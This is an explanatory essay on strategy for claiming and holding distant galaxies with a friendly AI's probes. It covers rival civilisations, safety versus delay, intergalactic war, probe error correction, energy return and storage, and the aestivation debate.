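A rival that appears to be 3 billion light years away is closer than it looks, because its frontier has been advancing behind the light we see. If it expands at a fraction f of light speed, the remaining gap is (1 − f) times the original distance. At 30% of light speed, the frontier is 2.1 billion light years away. At 99%, it is 30 million light years away, and the border will form 15 million light years from home. Higher speeds help us reach more galaxies, but above about 75% of light speed we lose more to the rival's head start than we gain.

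Across a wide range of expansion speeds, a rival 8 billion light years away would leave us only about twice the volume that one just outside our supercluster would, because the more distant rival has longer to expand before its light reaches us. Two rivals would be much worse. If they appeared 3 billion light years away and at right angles to each other in the sky, then at expansion speeds above about 76% of light speed we would run into one or the other in every direction.

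Olson calls these best cases, since the rival might be further along when we see it and there might be others we can't see yet. But the outcomes in the worst rows of the table are the least likely, because the fastest expanders are visible so briefly.

### Where to send the fastest probes

Sandberg advised that a civilisation racing against aliens should concentrate on galaxies about as far away as the expected spacing between rivals. Galaxies much closer than that will probably still be free when its probes arrive, but there are few of them. There are many more galaxies much farther away, but another civilisation will probably have taken them already.

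The advice holds up, but some of the formulas behind it need correcting. Sandberg defines λ as a rate per unit of space and time, then treats λ^(−1/3) as a distance, which would be right only if λ were a density in space. For a rate, the spacing is the fourth root given earlier. He also says expanding territories start to overlap once each has grown by about half the average spacing. But that is roughly the full distance to the nearest neighbour, and two equal frontiers meet when each has covered half that distance, or about a quarter of the average spacing.

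It is simple enough to redo the calculation for a density. Suppose there are n civilisations per cubic light year, scattered at random, and that all start together at equal speeds. We get a galaxy at distance r if no rival started closer to it than we did, which has a probability of

exp(−4πnr³/3).

The number of galaxies at distance r grows as r². Multiplying this by the chance that we reach a galaxy at that distance first gives the number we can expect to win there. If n is the density of civilisations and D = n^(−1/3) is their typical spacing, this number peaks at 0.54D, and four fifths of the galaxies we win lie between about 0.3D and 0.8D. If D is a billion light years, the most important targets are 300 to 800 million light years away, at around half the spacing Sandberg names.

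When the density of civilisations is unknown, Sandberg suggests spreading effort across distances. If every power of ten is equally likely, he finds that the priority given to a distance r should fall as 1/r, out to the limit of the reachable universe. Each doubling of distance then gets equal effort, whether λ is a rate or a density. If frontiers expand at nearly light speed, competition stops mattering when there is less than about one civilisation per sphere of radius 33 billion light years.

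An AI that could launch probes at every reachable galaxy using six hours of collected sunlight wouldn't have to leave any out. It would use the rule to decide which probes should get extra speed or more backups.

### Safety against speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He used "existential risk" to mean the chance of losing humanity's long-term future altogether. His estimate did not account for rival civilisations. If the expansion of the universe were the only way delay lost us resources, the break-even delay would be about 50 million years.

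Rivals shorten it. The rule of thumb gives a 1% loss when 3ft/D = 0.01, so at close to light speed

t = D/300.

If D is a billion light years, a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival is worth a delay of up to 3.3 million years. The limit is 1.3 to 8.3 million years at the spacings implied by Hanson and his co-authors, and 330,000 years if rivals are only 100 million light years apart. These figures somewhat understate the value of safety, because a percentage point matters more when survival is in doubt. If humanity's chance of surviving is 50%, raising it to 51% increases the expected future by 2%, which doubles the delay worth accepting.

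Even a visible rival civilisation would not change the conclusion. In Olson's scenario where both sides expand at 99% of light speed, the frontier is 30 million light years away, and each year of delay loses us about one part in 30 million of what we could still get. Reducing risk by one percentage point would therefore make up for about 300,000 years of delay.

Fear of aliens is a very poor reason to race to build advanced AI. If rival civilisations are a billion light years apart, getting a friendly AI ten years sooner would increase our eventual territory by about one part in 33 million, and any plausible rush would add more risk than that.

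Delay can do serious harm through other dangers much closer to home. If humanity faces a one in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that a friendly AI would prevent, the expected loss from waiting a year is about 30,000 times as large from that danger as from rivals at a billion light years. People considering a slower path should weigh the added safety against risks like that one, and against the deaths the AI could prevent, before they consider alien expansion.

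Once a friendly AI exists and the dangers on Earth are under control, it can use the same figures to decide how long to spend checking its probes. A thousand years of testing would lose one part in 330,000 at that spacing, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that every probe shares a fatal flaw by more than that. A million years of debate before launch would lose 0.3%, or 3% if rivals were ten times closer. The AI could avoid most of that loss by launching the tested probes first and sending them people's decision once it is made.

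## Whether claimed space can be kept, and kept for human use

Probes that arrive first and work perfectly could still lose what they claim. A rival might take a galaxy by force, or the machines holding it might gradually stop serving people. Even if neither happens, nearly all the claimed galaxies will lose contact with Earth, which limits what people can do with them later.

### Burning what an invader came for

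Sandberg treats a claim as permanent once made. He argues that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy can threaten to waste everything it holds before an invader takes it. An invader who wanted only resources would therefore not attack, because it would use up resources and gain none.

How well the threat works depends on how much would survive the fire. Suppose an attack costs C, the galaxy is worth V, the attacker wins with probability p, and a share s of the galaxy's resources survives. Attacking pays if

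psV > C.

Sandberg's own results make C very small, because sending machines between galaxies uses a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources. If an attack uses resources worth a billionth of the prize and has an even chance of success, the defender must be able to destroy all but two billionths of the galaxy. It might be able to destroy fuel it had already gathered, but stars are much harder to destroy. Ćirković makes a similar argument in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, but only for resources other than stars.

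A friendly AI would also have trouble making a threat to destroy its own resources believable. It would be holding those resources for people, who would gain nothing from their destruction once an invasion had succeeded. To make the threat believable, the AI would have to commit itself in advance, and its makers might not want to build that commitment into billions of machines, any of which could mistake something else for an attack.

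Sandberg allows one exception, for invaders who want something other than resources. A civilisation that wanted to eliminate a future rival, or to prevent more minds from existing, would count a burnt galaxy as a success.

### How a war between galaxies might go

If the threat fails, the defender has to fight. Beren Millidge analysed a hypothetical war between two equally advanced civilisations, one controlling the whole Milky Way and the other the whole of Andromeda. He concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage and that the attacker would normally use more resources than it gained by conquering the galaxy.

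Lasers are the attacker's most frightening weapon. In Millidge's account, arrays powered by the stars of one galaxy could put about 10³⁵ watts on a single spot in the other. That would deliver enough energy in about two thousandths of a second to overcome the gravity that holds Earth together. (Millidge gives ten microseconds, which doesn't match his own power figure.) The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than light.

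The beam would be hard to aim at anything that can change course. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway, but a habitat that changed its velocity by up to one kilometre a second could, over those five million years, end up anywhere within about 17 light years of its expected position. Spreading the full 10³⁵ watts over a disc wide enough to cover all those positions would deliver about one watt per square metre, roughly a thousandth of the strength of sunlight on Earth.

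Solid projectiles can steer as they approach, so they can hit moving targets. But one travelling at 90% of light speed would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defender only has to push it slightly off course for it to almost certainly hit nothing. Invasion ships are even worse for the attacker. They have to brake, which would be visible for thousands of years, and they arrive without any industry in a galaxy full of industrialised enemies.

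Millidge's ideal defender therefore has no fixed centre. It takes its stars apart and divides the hydrogen among billions of habitats that move unpredictably. It also keeps sensors far outside the galaxy and hidden reserves for striking back.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of Millidge's physics, raises nine objections and still accepts that defenders probably have the advantage. Its main target is the lasers. A beam spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is about

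r = 1.22 λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the array. Millidge expects a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius from an array thousands of kilometres wide. For visible light and a 300-kilometre spot, the array would have to be about 48 million kilometres wide, a third of the distance from Earth to the Sun. He is out by a factor of roughly 10,000. The review puts the error at ten billion, but its own formula doesn't support that. Oddly, Millidge gets the same optics right elsewhere, when he calculates how large a telescope would need to be to make out a single kilometre in Andromeda.

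Correcting the mistake does little to protect a planet. An array 5,000 kilometres wide would make a spot about 3 million kilometres in radius, and 10³⁵ watts spread over that area is still trillions of times stronger than sunlight. Earth would last minutes instead of milliseconds. The review is right that signals would take too long to cross a galaxy for its lasers to coordinate as one array during a battle, but separate arrays could follow a schedule agreed long before. Its objection to Millidge's suggestion of sheltering behind a black hole is stronger, because the black hole's gravity would bend the passing light inwards and concentrate it on whatever was hiding there.

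The review suggests that deflecting a projectile would probably take a lot of energy. For a million-tonne projectile travelling at 90% of light speed, one light hour from a target 100 kilometres across, it estimates about 10²⁰ joules. But the projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so even on these figures the attacker has used a million times as much energy as the defender needs. Time is a bigger problem for the defender, because the projectile follows closely behind its own light. A defender who first saw it at one light hour would have less than seven minutes to respond, not the hour or more that the review allows. Without distant sensors, the defender might not have time to use its energy advantage.

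The review also criticises Millidge's assumption that the two sides are equal, and this criticism seems fair. A civilisation with a long head start might use the industry of hundreds of galaxies to attack one. Its lasers would still be inaccurate at such distances, but enough projectiles could overwhelm any defence. New claims would be the easiest to take. Millidge thinks a probe might need millions or tens of millions of years to build up a whole galaxy, and he expects wars mainly where two claimants arrive at about the same time.

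The more securely the AI holds a galaxy, the fewer uses remain for it. His defence would have the AI take the suns apart, so people who hadn't yet decided what they wanted could not later choose to leave the galaxy wild or live under its suns. A single station that left every star burning would preserve those choices but could hardly resist an attack.

### War among our own descendants

The attackers might be descendants of settlers from Earth rather than aliens. In a 2018 article for Nautilus, the philosopher Torres assumes that there are no other advanced civilisations and still expects settlement to lead to war. Populations on different worlds would change their bodies, minds and beliefs until they could barely understand one another. Each would then arm itself in case the others attacked, and see its neighbours' weapons as a threat. International relations theorists call this the security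 dilemma, and it can cause a war that nobody wanted.

On Earth, a government can break the spiral by punishing whoever strikes first. Torres thinks space is too big for such a government. Even a planet 20.4 light years away, which is close by astronomical standards, would take 82 years to reach at a quarter of light speed, and news of the ship's arrival would take another 20 to come back. Torres also doubts that deterrence would work, because a victim with countless neighbours might not know which one to retaliate against. Defensive technology has often lagged behind offensive technology, and with powerful enough weapons a short period of weakness could be fatal.

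The philosopher John Danaher points out in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) that the argument shows at most that we couldn't rule out a terrible war. He thinks isolation might make conflict less likely, because colonies that rarely communicate and don't share resources have little to fight over, and it isn't obvious why anyone should care what another colony is doing 200 light years away.

In his reply to Torres, Ćirković goes further and calls interstellar warfare close to a contradiction in terms. He argues that defenders would have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces. He also dismisses Torres's weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Just pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would require about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the entire mass-energy of more than 3,000 suns, and would take tens of millions of years. If such weapons did exist, he adds,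 staying on Earth would leave us an easy target for any aliens who had them.

Ćirković is too confident on two points. He expects aggression to fade once minds are no longer the product of natural selection, but a machine built to collect resources could fight for them without inherited anger. He also says nobody would bother to plunder a defended star while billions of undefended ones remained. That may hold during settlement, but the goal of claiming first is to leave no star undefended.

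The two sides are partly talking about different distances. Ćirković distinguishes settlement near the Sun, where messages take years or decades, from settlement of other galaxies, where they take millions of years. Millidge thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars than between galaxies. Torres's fears are therefore most plausible inside the Milky Way, among peoples close enough to reach each other within a lifetime or two. A claim-first AI could avoid founding separate peoples, at least while its probes only held territory and waited. The probes would have no reason to fight each other unless their goals diverged.

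### If attackers have the advantage

If Millidge and Ćirković are wrong, galaxies would go to whoever could assemble the largest force. Arriving first would then be less of an advantage, though it would still give a civilisation more territory from which to arm itself. But any resources the AI used for arms would no longer be available to people.

Unused stores of fuel would be especially exposed, since an invader would find the fuel already collected. In the discussion of his Eudaimonians, Shulman conceded that the need for defence could upset very long-term plans, such as drawing energy from a system slowly over trillions of years. If so, he said, a civilisation could at least use its resources quickly. But an AI holding resources until people decide what to do with them would defeat the purpose of its claim by using them quickly.

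The danger depends on how often attacks come. Suppose each galaxy faces a serious attack once every 100 million years and loses half the time, so its yearly risk of defeat is one in 200 million. The AI would then lose about 0.5% of the claimed galaxies if it waited a million years for people to make up their minds, and practically all of them if it waited until the universe was cold. Cosmic expansion will eventually carry each cluster of galaxies out of its enemies' reach, but that takes around 150 billion years, long enough for an average of 750 defeats per galaxy at this rate. Even where attackers have the advantage, then, people could take a long time to think, but the AI could not count on storing fuel for the distant future.

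### Keeping the instructions intact

Humans could lose a galaxy without an invasion if the machines holding it stopped serving them. Living things mutate each time they reproduce, and over billions of years their descendants can become almost anything. Shulman argued that digital probes could resist such changes far better, because they can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct any differences.

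The arithmetic is on his side. Suppose that each probe carries an exabyte of instructions and that every stored bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping in a given year. A single copy would pick up about eight million errors a year. Now give the probe nine copies, which it compares annually and corrects by majority vote. An error survives only if at least five copies go wrong at the same place in the same year, and the chance of that for any one bit is about

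126p⁵,

where p is the chance of a flip. With 10²² probes, one for each star in the reachable universe, and 10 billion years of operation, the chance that even one bit anywhere ever changes is about one in 10 million. This assumes that errors strike the copies independently and that the voting machinery works.

Error correction guarantees only that a probe's instructions stay the same. In a 1998 online discussion, Hanson thought it unclear how much such probes would mutate. Even without random errors, a probe that has to repair itself, invent new methods and design its own successors will change itself deliberately. A successor could keep every bit of the original instructions and interpret them differently. Error correction also preserves any mistakes in the instructions and copies them to every galaxy the probes reach.

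### Competition at the frontier

Even a little variation could matter if competition rewards it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, described settlement as a wave of "seeds" that grow into colonies around stars and launch new seeds towards stars further out. If nobody can enforce property rights over the unclaimed stars ahead, the colonists who travel fastest on average will eventually be the only ones left at the leading edge. Colonies that hold resources back for other purposes fall behind those that use whatever gets them to the next star sooner. In the extreme, settlers use up most of what they reach in the race to reach more.

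The result needs many generations. A strain of coloniser that begins as one in a million and founds 1% more frontier colonies per generation than the others would take about 1,400 generations to match them in number. Settlers who crossed the Milky Way in hops of 10 light years would go through 10,000 generations, so the strain would dominate long before they finished. After only three generations, however, its numbers relative to the others would have grown by just 3%.

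Armstrong and Sandberg's plan requires about three, because the first probes fly straight to their target galaxies. Sandberg himself later drew this contrast with Hanson, but cautioned that the plan was not designed for maximum speed, so competition within the expanding civilisation could still push it towards a different strategy.

Colonisers would also have reason to burn the commons only if they gained something by it. By Sandberg's formula, the mass-energy of one solar system could send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of the 10²² other stars in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed, assuming perfect conversion of mass into energy. (The figure in his paper is ten times lower, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) Even if real engines used only a millionth of the energy, the expansion would consume only about one part in 10¹⁶ of the resources it reached.

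A civilisation at 96% of light speed can gain at most four more percentage points however much it burns, and dust and radiation may hold it below that. This bears on Carlsmith's fear that a rival might burn a galaxy to travel 1% faster. Sandberg found two cases in which using vast resources still makes sense. In the first, the route is so dangerous that a civilisation has to send huge numbers of probes to get one through. In the second, two rivals have both reached the top speed, and each keeps sending extra probes in the hope that one of them arrives first. This second case could use up any amount of resources, and neither side can stop alone without conceding the contested galaxies.

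A single AI could at least prevent such a contest among its own probes. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, and coordinating later is very difficult. Hanson told a critic of the 1998 paper that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the colonization wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. The AI could instead give every probe the same rules before launch, so that none had a reason to break away.

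That works only while one AI controls the launches. Millidge points out that the launchers for a project this size would be too conspicuous to hide in the solar system but easy to hide in a fully settled galaxy, where any star could power them. If independent powers spread through the Milky Way before agreeing on rules, each could start its own race. Even if they did agree, their rules would not bind an alien civilisation at the frontier.

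### How much could be brought home

Even if the AI defends its galaxies and its probes keep following its instructions, people at home couldn't use most of what it holds. Sending matter back would mean launching a galaxy's worth of mass against the expansion of space, so Millidge considers sending energy instead. Machines would take the stars apart and drop the matter into spinning black holes, which might turn 30 to 40% of its mass into radiation. The machines would then convert the radiation into a laser beam aimed at the Milky Way. At a million watts per square metre, people would need a receiver about 12 light years wide for each galaxy's beam.

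Millidge estimates that 1 to 8% of the reachable mass-energy could come home this way. A simple calculation supports the lower end of that range. Expansion stretches light on its journey and so reduces its energy. If a probe travels at nearly light speed to a galaxy at distance d and starts sending energy back at once, the share that survives the trip is about

(R − 2d)/(R − d),

where R is the radius of the reachable universe. At 5 billion light years, 57% of the energy gets home. At 7.5 billion it is 17%, and at half of R nothing arrives. Adding this up over all the galaxies within that limit gives 4.6% of the reachable total, or between 1 and 2% after the losses at the black holes. Any delay in starting the beam reduces it further.

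The table shows what people at home could expect from galaxies at different distances, using Ord's average density and probes close to light speed.

| Distance from Earth today | Galaxies within that distance | Contact with home |
|---|---|---|
| Local Group | 55 | Travel and messages in both directions, indefinitely |
| 5 billion light years | 470 million | Reports, and useful amounts of energy |
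| 8.2 billion light years | 2.1 billion | At the outer edge, a single report |
| 13.3 billion light years | 8.9 billion | Beyond 8.2 billion, orders out but no answer |

In all but a small part of the territory, "later human use" has to mean use by someone already there. People might send their own minds as data, if that turns out to be possible, and have the probes build bodies or computers for them, but they could never return or report back. The probes might instead create new people from stored information, or fill a galaxy with artificial minds that share human values. Claiming the outer galaxies therefore makes sense only for people who value good lives that will never have any contact with their own. Millidge thinks those who care only about a civilisation they could one day hear from should lean slightly against claiming these galaxies, because of the resources it would take.

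Bringing energy home also conflicts with waiting. Energy from a galaxy near the limit can reach Earth only if transmission starts soon after the probe arrives, so people on Earth would lose that energy while they debated. Sending it would also use up the galaxy, leaving nothing for anyone who might have lived there.

### Instructions that nobody can correct

People usually have to notice a fault before they can correct it, and nobody at home could notice one in the outer galaxies, even while orders from home could still reach those galaxies.

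Nearby probes could serve as a test. If the probes sent to Andromeda went wrong soon after landing, people on Earth would find out about five million years after launch. A correction sent then would overtake a probe travelling at 99% of light speed about 500 million light years from Earth, so the great majority of probes would receive it before they landed. But this test catches only faults that appear early and that all the probes share. A fault that emerged after 10 billion years of operation, or only when probes met aliens, might be discovered too late for any message to help.

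The ability to receive corrections makes probes vulnerable. An enemy who could forge an order would gain a galaxy without fighting for it, and a group that seized the transmitters on Earth could redirect nearly all of the probes. Ignoring every message would prevent this but leave the probes stuck with their original instructions. To accept messages safely, they would need a way to tell who was entitled to give orders, which is hard to specify when the humans of a billion years from now may have changed beyond recognition, split into factions or died out.

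Every probe also needs instructions for what to do if it receives no messages. It might wait for ever, follow some general description of human values, or leave the galaxy to whatever life evolves there. People can revise this default as long as their messages reach the probe. After that, the last version it received is final for its galaxy. If a catastrophe destroyed civilisation on Earth soon after launch, the default set at launch would govern every probe.

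People can't leave the use of space entirely open when they launch probes. Before the first one left, its makers would need good evidence that it would interpret its instructions as intended, and keep doing so through every redesign of itself, with nobody watching. They would also need a default they could accept for billions of galaxies. Waiting forever is the easiest default to write and perhaps the safest, but those galaxies would then never be used.

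## How much is lost physically while resources stand unused

While a probe guards a galaxy and waits for orders, starlight keeps escaping, so a long wait leaves less energy for whoever eventually uses the galaxy. The size of the loss depends on which kinds of energy they will be able to use.

### What one star loses

The Sun radiates about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. Its mass is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules by E = mc², so it loses about 7 parts in 100 trillion of that total each year.

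No known engine converts the whole mass of ordinary matter into energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass as energy, and about 70% of the Sun is hydrogen. A civilisation could get about 9 × 10⁴⁴ joules by fusing all of that hydrogen, and would lose 1 part in 70 billion of this energy each year it waited. A civilisation that could only collect sunlight would have less. The Sun has about 4.7 billion years left on the main sequence, the long stable stage in which a star burns the hydrogen in its core, and by the end it will be about 50% brighter than it is now. It therefore emits roughly 1 part in 6 billion of its remaining main-sequence light each year.

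The Sun wastes the same amount of energy whether people can only collect sunlight or can convert its whole mass, but the loss is about 2,500 times as large a share of what they could use if they can only collect sunlight. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate that a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into energy over 10 billion years. The helium it leaves behind weighs almost as much as the hydrogen did, and an engine that could run on any kind of matter could use it just as well. Even if every star fused its hydrogen all the way to iron, where fusion stops releasing energy, less than 1% of the mass would escape as radiation. People with such an engine could take as long as they liked to decide without losing more than that to fusion.

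### What a galaxy loses

Diffractor's plan to capture and store everything relies on an engine of roughly this kind, which would drop the Milky Way's matter into its central black hole and later draw energy from the hole's spin. Diffractor puts the energy available at 5 × 10⁵⁷ joules, compared with 1.6 × 10⁴⁴ joules of starlight a year. An idle galaxy would then lose about 3 parts in 100 trillion of that energy a year, or 3 parts in 100 million over a million years of debate. If the rate stayed constant, losing 1% would take 300 billion years. If fusion were the only source, the loss would be about 2 parts in a trillion a year. The galaxy loses a smaller share than the Sun does because most stars are much dimmer for their mass.

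Stars are also only a small part of the matter in the universe. Sandberg and his co-authors estimate in the same paper that the gas between galaxies in a supercluster has 17 times the mass of the stars, and dark matter about 100 times. Nobody knows how to use dark matter, and the gas is so thin that collecting it might not be worthwhile. But if a later civilisation could use either, the starlight lost in the meantime would matter even less.

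Besides starlight, galaxies lose matter to black holes and escaping gas. The heaviest stars collapse into black holes, which lock up about 2.5% of the mass that goes into new stars. In a galaxy that forms one solar mass of stars a year, that is nearly 30 times the mass lost as starlight. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest seeding gas clouds with dust so that they break up into smaller stars. This would take about three Earth masses of dust a year. Galaxies also expel gas at between 0.01 and 10 times the rate at which they form stars. In large galaxies less than 4% of this gas escapes for good, so even at the highest rate, a galaxy like the Milky Way would lose only about 4 parts in a trillion of its matter a year. Gas falling in from outside may more than replace this loss.

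A holder could reduce some of these losses without using the galaxy for anything. *Hidden universal expansion*, an essay introducing the paper, observes that even a sleeping civilisation should have machines collecting gas and keeping stars from drifting away. An AI that wanted to keep the wilderness option open would have to forgo most of this work.

### Taking fuel out of stars

The obvious way to stop a star from wasting fuel is to remove the fuel, which engineers call star lifting. Lifting a kilogram of matter from the Sun's surface out of its gravity takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, a few ten-thousandths of what fusing a kilogram of hydrogen would release. Scoggins and Kipping (2022) calculated in *Lazarus Stars* that a civilisation would have to remove around 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, about a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, to keep the Sun from getting too bright for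 its planets. An efficient method would need 0.03% of the Sun's output, and driving the gas off with lasers would need about 3%.

One estimate is that lifting mass from the Sun would add 6 to 10 billion years to its life. But in a simulation in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry 2026), lifting 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year removed 13% of the Sun's mass and extended its main sequence by only 400 million years.

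The difference probably comes from the method. Scoggins and Kipping assumed that a star trimmed to a given mass would behave like an ordinary star of that mass and age. But a trimmed star has spent billions of years burning as a heavier one, so fusion has left more helium in its core. They acknowledged this problem, and Harry avoided it by removing the mass inside a simulation of the star's evolution. Lifting did dim the simulated Sun, which was 12% fainter at the end of its main sequence than the Sun is today, whereas an untouched Sun would be 55% brighter.

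Both calculations were meant to keep a planet habitable, but an AI that only wanted to save fuel could remove far more mass. Small stars burn very slowly, and Scoggins and Kipping find that a star cut down to a tenth of the Sun's mass could last for trillions of years. Ten such stars would contain as much matter as the Sun and together give off only about 1% as much light. Balls of gas below about 8% of the Sun's mass never sustain ordinary hydrogen fusion. Jupiter, for example, has kept its hydrogen unburnt for 4.6 billion years. Harry estimates that fusing suitable fuel from our four giant planets could light the Earth for 9 million billion years as brightly as the Sun does.

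Cold gas is the least speculative way to store a star's energy, since it needs no new physics, but extracting the gas takes a long time. Pulling the Sun apart completely would use all the energy it emits in around 30 million years. If people will decide within a million years, an AI would save almost nothing by starting to dismantle their suns before then.

### Black holes and antimatter as stores

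Black holes could release far more energy than fusion, because matter falling into a spinning hole can turn 30 to 40% of its mass into radiation. A holder could store its matter as cold gas and feed it to a hole when people wanted the energy.

Diffractor would put the matter in first and store the energy as spin. Some of a spinning hole's mass belongs to its rotation. The rest is what physicists call the irreducible mass, which no process of this kind can extract. For a hole spinning as fast as possible, the irreducible mass is 1/√2 of the total, so the most anyone could get back is

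1 − 1/√2 ≈ 29%.

Real methods may recover much less. In the Penrose process, an object thrown close to a spinning black hole splits in two. One piece falls in, and the other comes out with more energy than the whole object had. *On the single versus the repetitive Penrose process* (2024) gives an efficiency of 14.5% for a single throw. Each throw changes the hole, so later throws can't all work as well as the first. If they did, a series of throws could extract all the rotational energy, which would violate the conservation of energy.

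Ruffini (2024), in *The role of the irreducible mass in repetitive Penrose energy extraction processes*, calculates how much energy repeated throws can extract from a black hole, accounting for how each throw changes the hole. One series stopped after 8 throws with 1.16% of the hole's mass extracted, and another after 34 throws with just 0.42%. In the longer series, the energy still available fell by more than half, and nearly all of the lost energy became irreducible mass. Other methods, such as using magnetic fields, might extract more, but nobody has shown how to reach the 29% limit. If people could recover only 1.16% of a galaxy's mass, starlight would use up a little under one part in a trillion of their store each year.

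The physics of extracting energy from spinning black holes is fairly secure, and astronomers think some natural jets draw on the same energy. Whether a galaxy's stars could be moved into one is less certain. Doing so would be irreversible and would rule out sunlit planets or wilderness, just as dismantling the stars for defence would.

Very small black holes would in theory return nearly all their mass as energy. Stephen Hawking predicted that a black hole evaporates into radiation, with a lifetime proportional to the cube of its mass. A hole of about 70 million tonnes would last roughly a billion years and be smaller than a proton. Nobody could reduce its output. It would release half its energy in the last eighth of its life, much of it as gamma rays and as neutrinos, which pass through almost anything. A holder could build holes of different sizes that run out at different times, but would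 have to set the schedule in advance. No one has observed Hawking radiation or knows how to make such a hole.

Antimatter would be easier to use on demand. It annihilates completely on contact with ordinary matter, although with hydrogen and antihydrogen about half of the energy escapes as neutrinos. People could store it as a cloud of frozen antihydrogen, light years from anything it might touch. But they would first have to make the antimatter with energy from another source. If black holes converted 40% of matter into energy and annihilation wasted half of that, people would get back at most 20% of the energy in the original matter. Laboratories have made only minute amounts of antihydrogen, so of these plans, storing a galaxy's energy as antimatter has the most speculative engineering, though not the most speculative physics.

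### Why waiting could be a gain

All of these methods are meant to keep the loss small. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed that a civilisation could get far more out of its resources by waiting to use them. They called this aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and suggested it might explain why we see no aliens.

Their argument starts from Landauer's limit, which ties the least energy needed to erase one bit of information to the temperature of the surroundings:

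E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero. The physicist Rolf Landauer published it in 1961. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, gives the cost as 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and a thirtieth of that at 10 kelvins. A computer that never erased anything could avoid the cost in principle, but any real computer makes errors, and it has to erase bits to correct them.

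A civilisation can get some of this benefit now by moving its computers away from the stars. Radiation left over from the Big Bang limits the gain, because it keeps even empty space at about 2.7 kelvins. Cold computers also need very large radiators, because a surface gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. By Garrett's figures, radiating one watt at 12 kelvins takes 425 square metres of radiator.

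The background radiation cools as space expands. After a little over a trillion years, it will be fainter than the radiation produced by the accelerating expansion itself, which never gets colder than about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. That is 10³⁰ times colder than space is today, so the same energy could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. On these figures, the mass-energy of the Earth alone would then power more computing than burning the whole observable universe would now.

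The factor of 10³⁰ is a theoretical maximum. Computers produce heat, so a civilisation could only stay that cold by using energy almost infinitely slowly. Protons may also decay eventually, which would set a deadline. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* describes a civilisation that has to use up a supercluster's ordinary matter within 10³³ years. Its waste heat would keep it at about 8 millionths of a kelvin. That is still about 350,000 times colder than space is now, but the gain is smaller than the maximum by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁴.

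For a shorter wait, the gain is tiny. The background temperature now falls by about 1 part in 14 billion a year, so after a million years of debate each joule would erase only 0.007% more bits. Even so, if the argument is right, this gain would be about 2,000 times the share of Diffractor's store lost to starlight in that time.

### The reply from Bennett, Hanson and Riedel

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that waiting has no such physical advantage. Charles Bennett is one of the founders of the physics of computation, so people took the objection seriously. The page for *Anders Sandberg on three new resolutions to the Fermi Paradox* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview that had promoted the idea, has carried a notice since April 2019 that the theory is strongly disputed.

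Bennett and his colleagues reply that erasing a bit moves disorder, which physicists measure as entropy, somewhere else rather than destroying it. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to move that entropy into surroundings at temperature T. The aestivation argument assumes that the entropy can go only into the background radiation. Bennett's group built a model in which this was true, with a store that could supply plenty of energy but absorb no entropy, and in that model waiting did help.

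The real universe is full of things that can absorb entropy. Suppose a civilisation has a hot block of matter and a cold one. It can run an engine on the heat flowing between them and use the engine to push entropy out of a computer's memory into the cold block. This works until the blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the blocks' entropy at the start and S_max is the most they could have with the same energy. The difference is called negentropy, and on this account it is the resource that computing really uses up. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so the civilisation can erase the same number of bits today or in a trillion years.

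Energy used for computing today can still be useful later. Energy is conserved, so if the blocks are well insulated, they end up warm with all of it still inside. When the sky is colder, the civilisation can run another engine between the warm blocks and the sky. Computing early uses up the temperature difference between the blocks but keeps the later bonus from the colder sky.

Patience matters only at that second stage. If the blocks have a heat capacity C and a temperature T_R, and the sky is at T, the number of further bits they can erase is

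(C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

With blocks at 300 kelvins and the sky at 3 kelvins, the second bracket is about 94. If the civilisation waits until the sky reaches 0.003 kelvins, the bracket rises to about 100,000. A greedy civilisation that lets heat flow out whenever the sky cools a little gets the first 94 and almost nothing after that, because halving the size of each temperature step doubles the number of rounds but quarters the bits erased in each, which halves the total.

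Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue, a civilisation would not have to wait while unclaimed matter remained. It could trap some background radiation in an insulated box and use it as a new place to put entropy. Because the entropy stays in the box, the civilisation can still recover the later bonus. Waiting becomes necessary only when the civilisation controls all the matter within reach and has evened out every usable difference in temperature and composition.

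Sandberg had argued about this with Hanson on a mailing list years earlier. In *for the fermi paradox fans*, Sandberg (2014) asked how anyone could put a bit into the background radiation reversibly. He accepted that a store of blank memory or spinning matter could absorb entropy instead, but suspected that making such a store would take more energy now than in a colder future. That may be true of stores people have to make, but it doesn't apply to the huge ones that already exist in nature.

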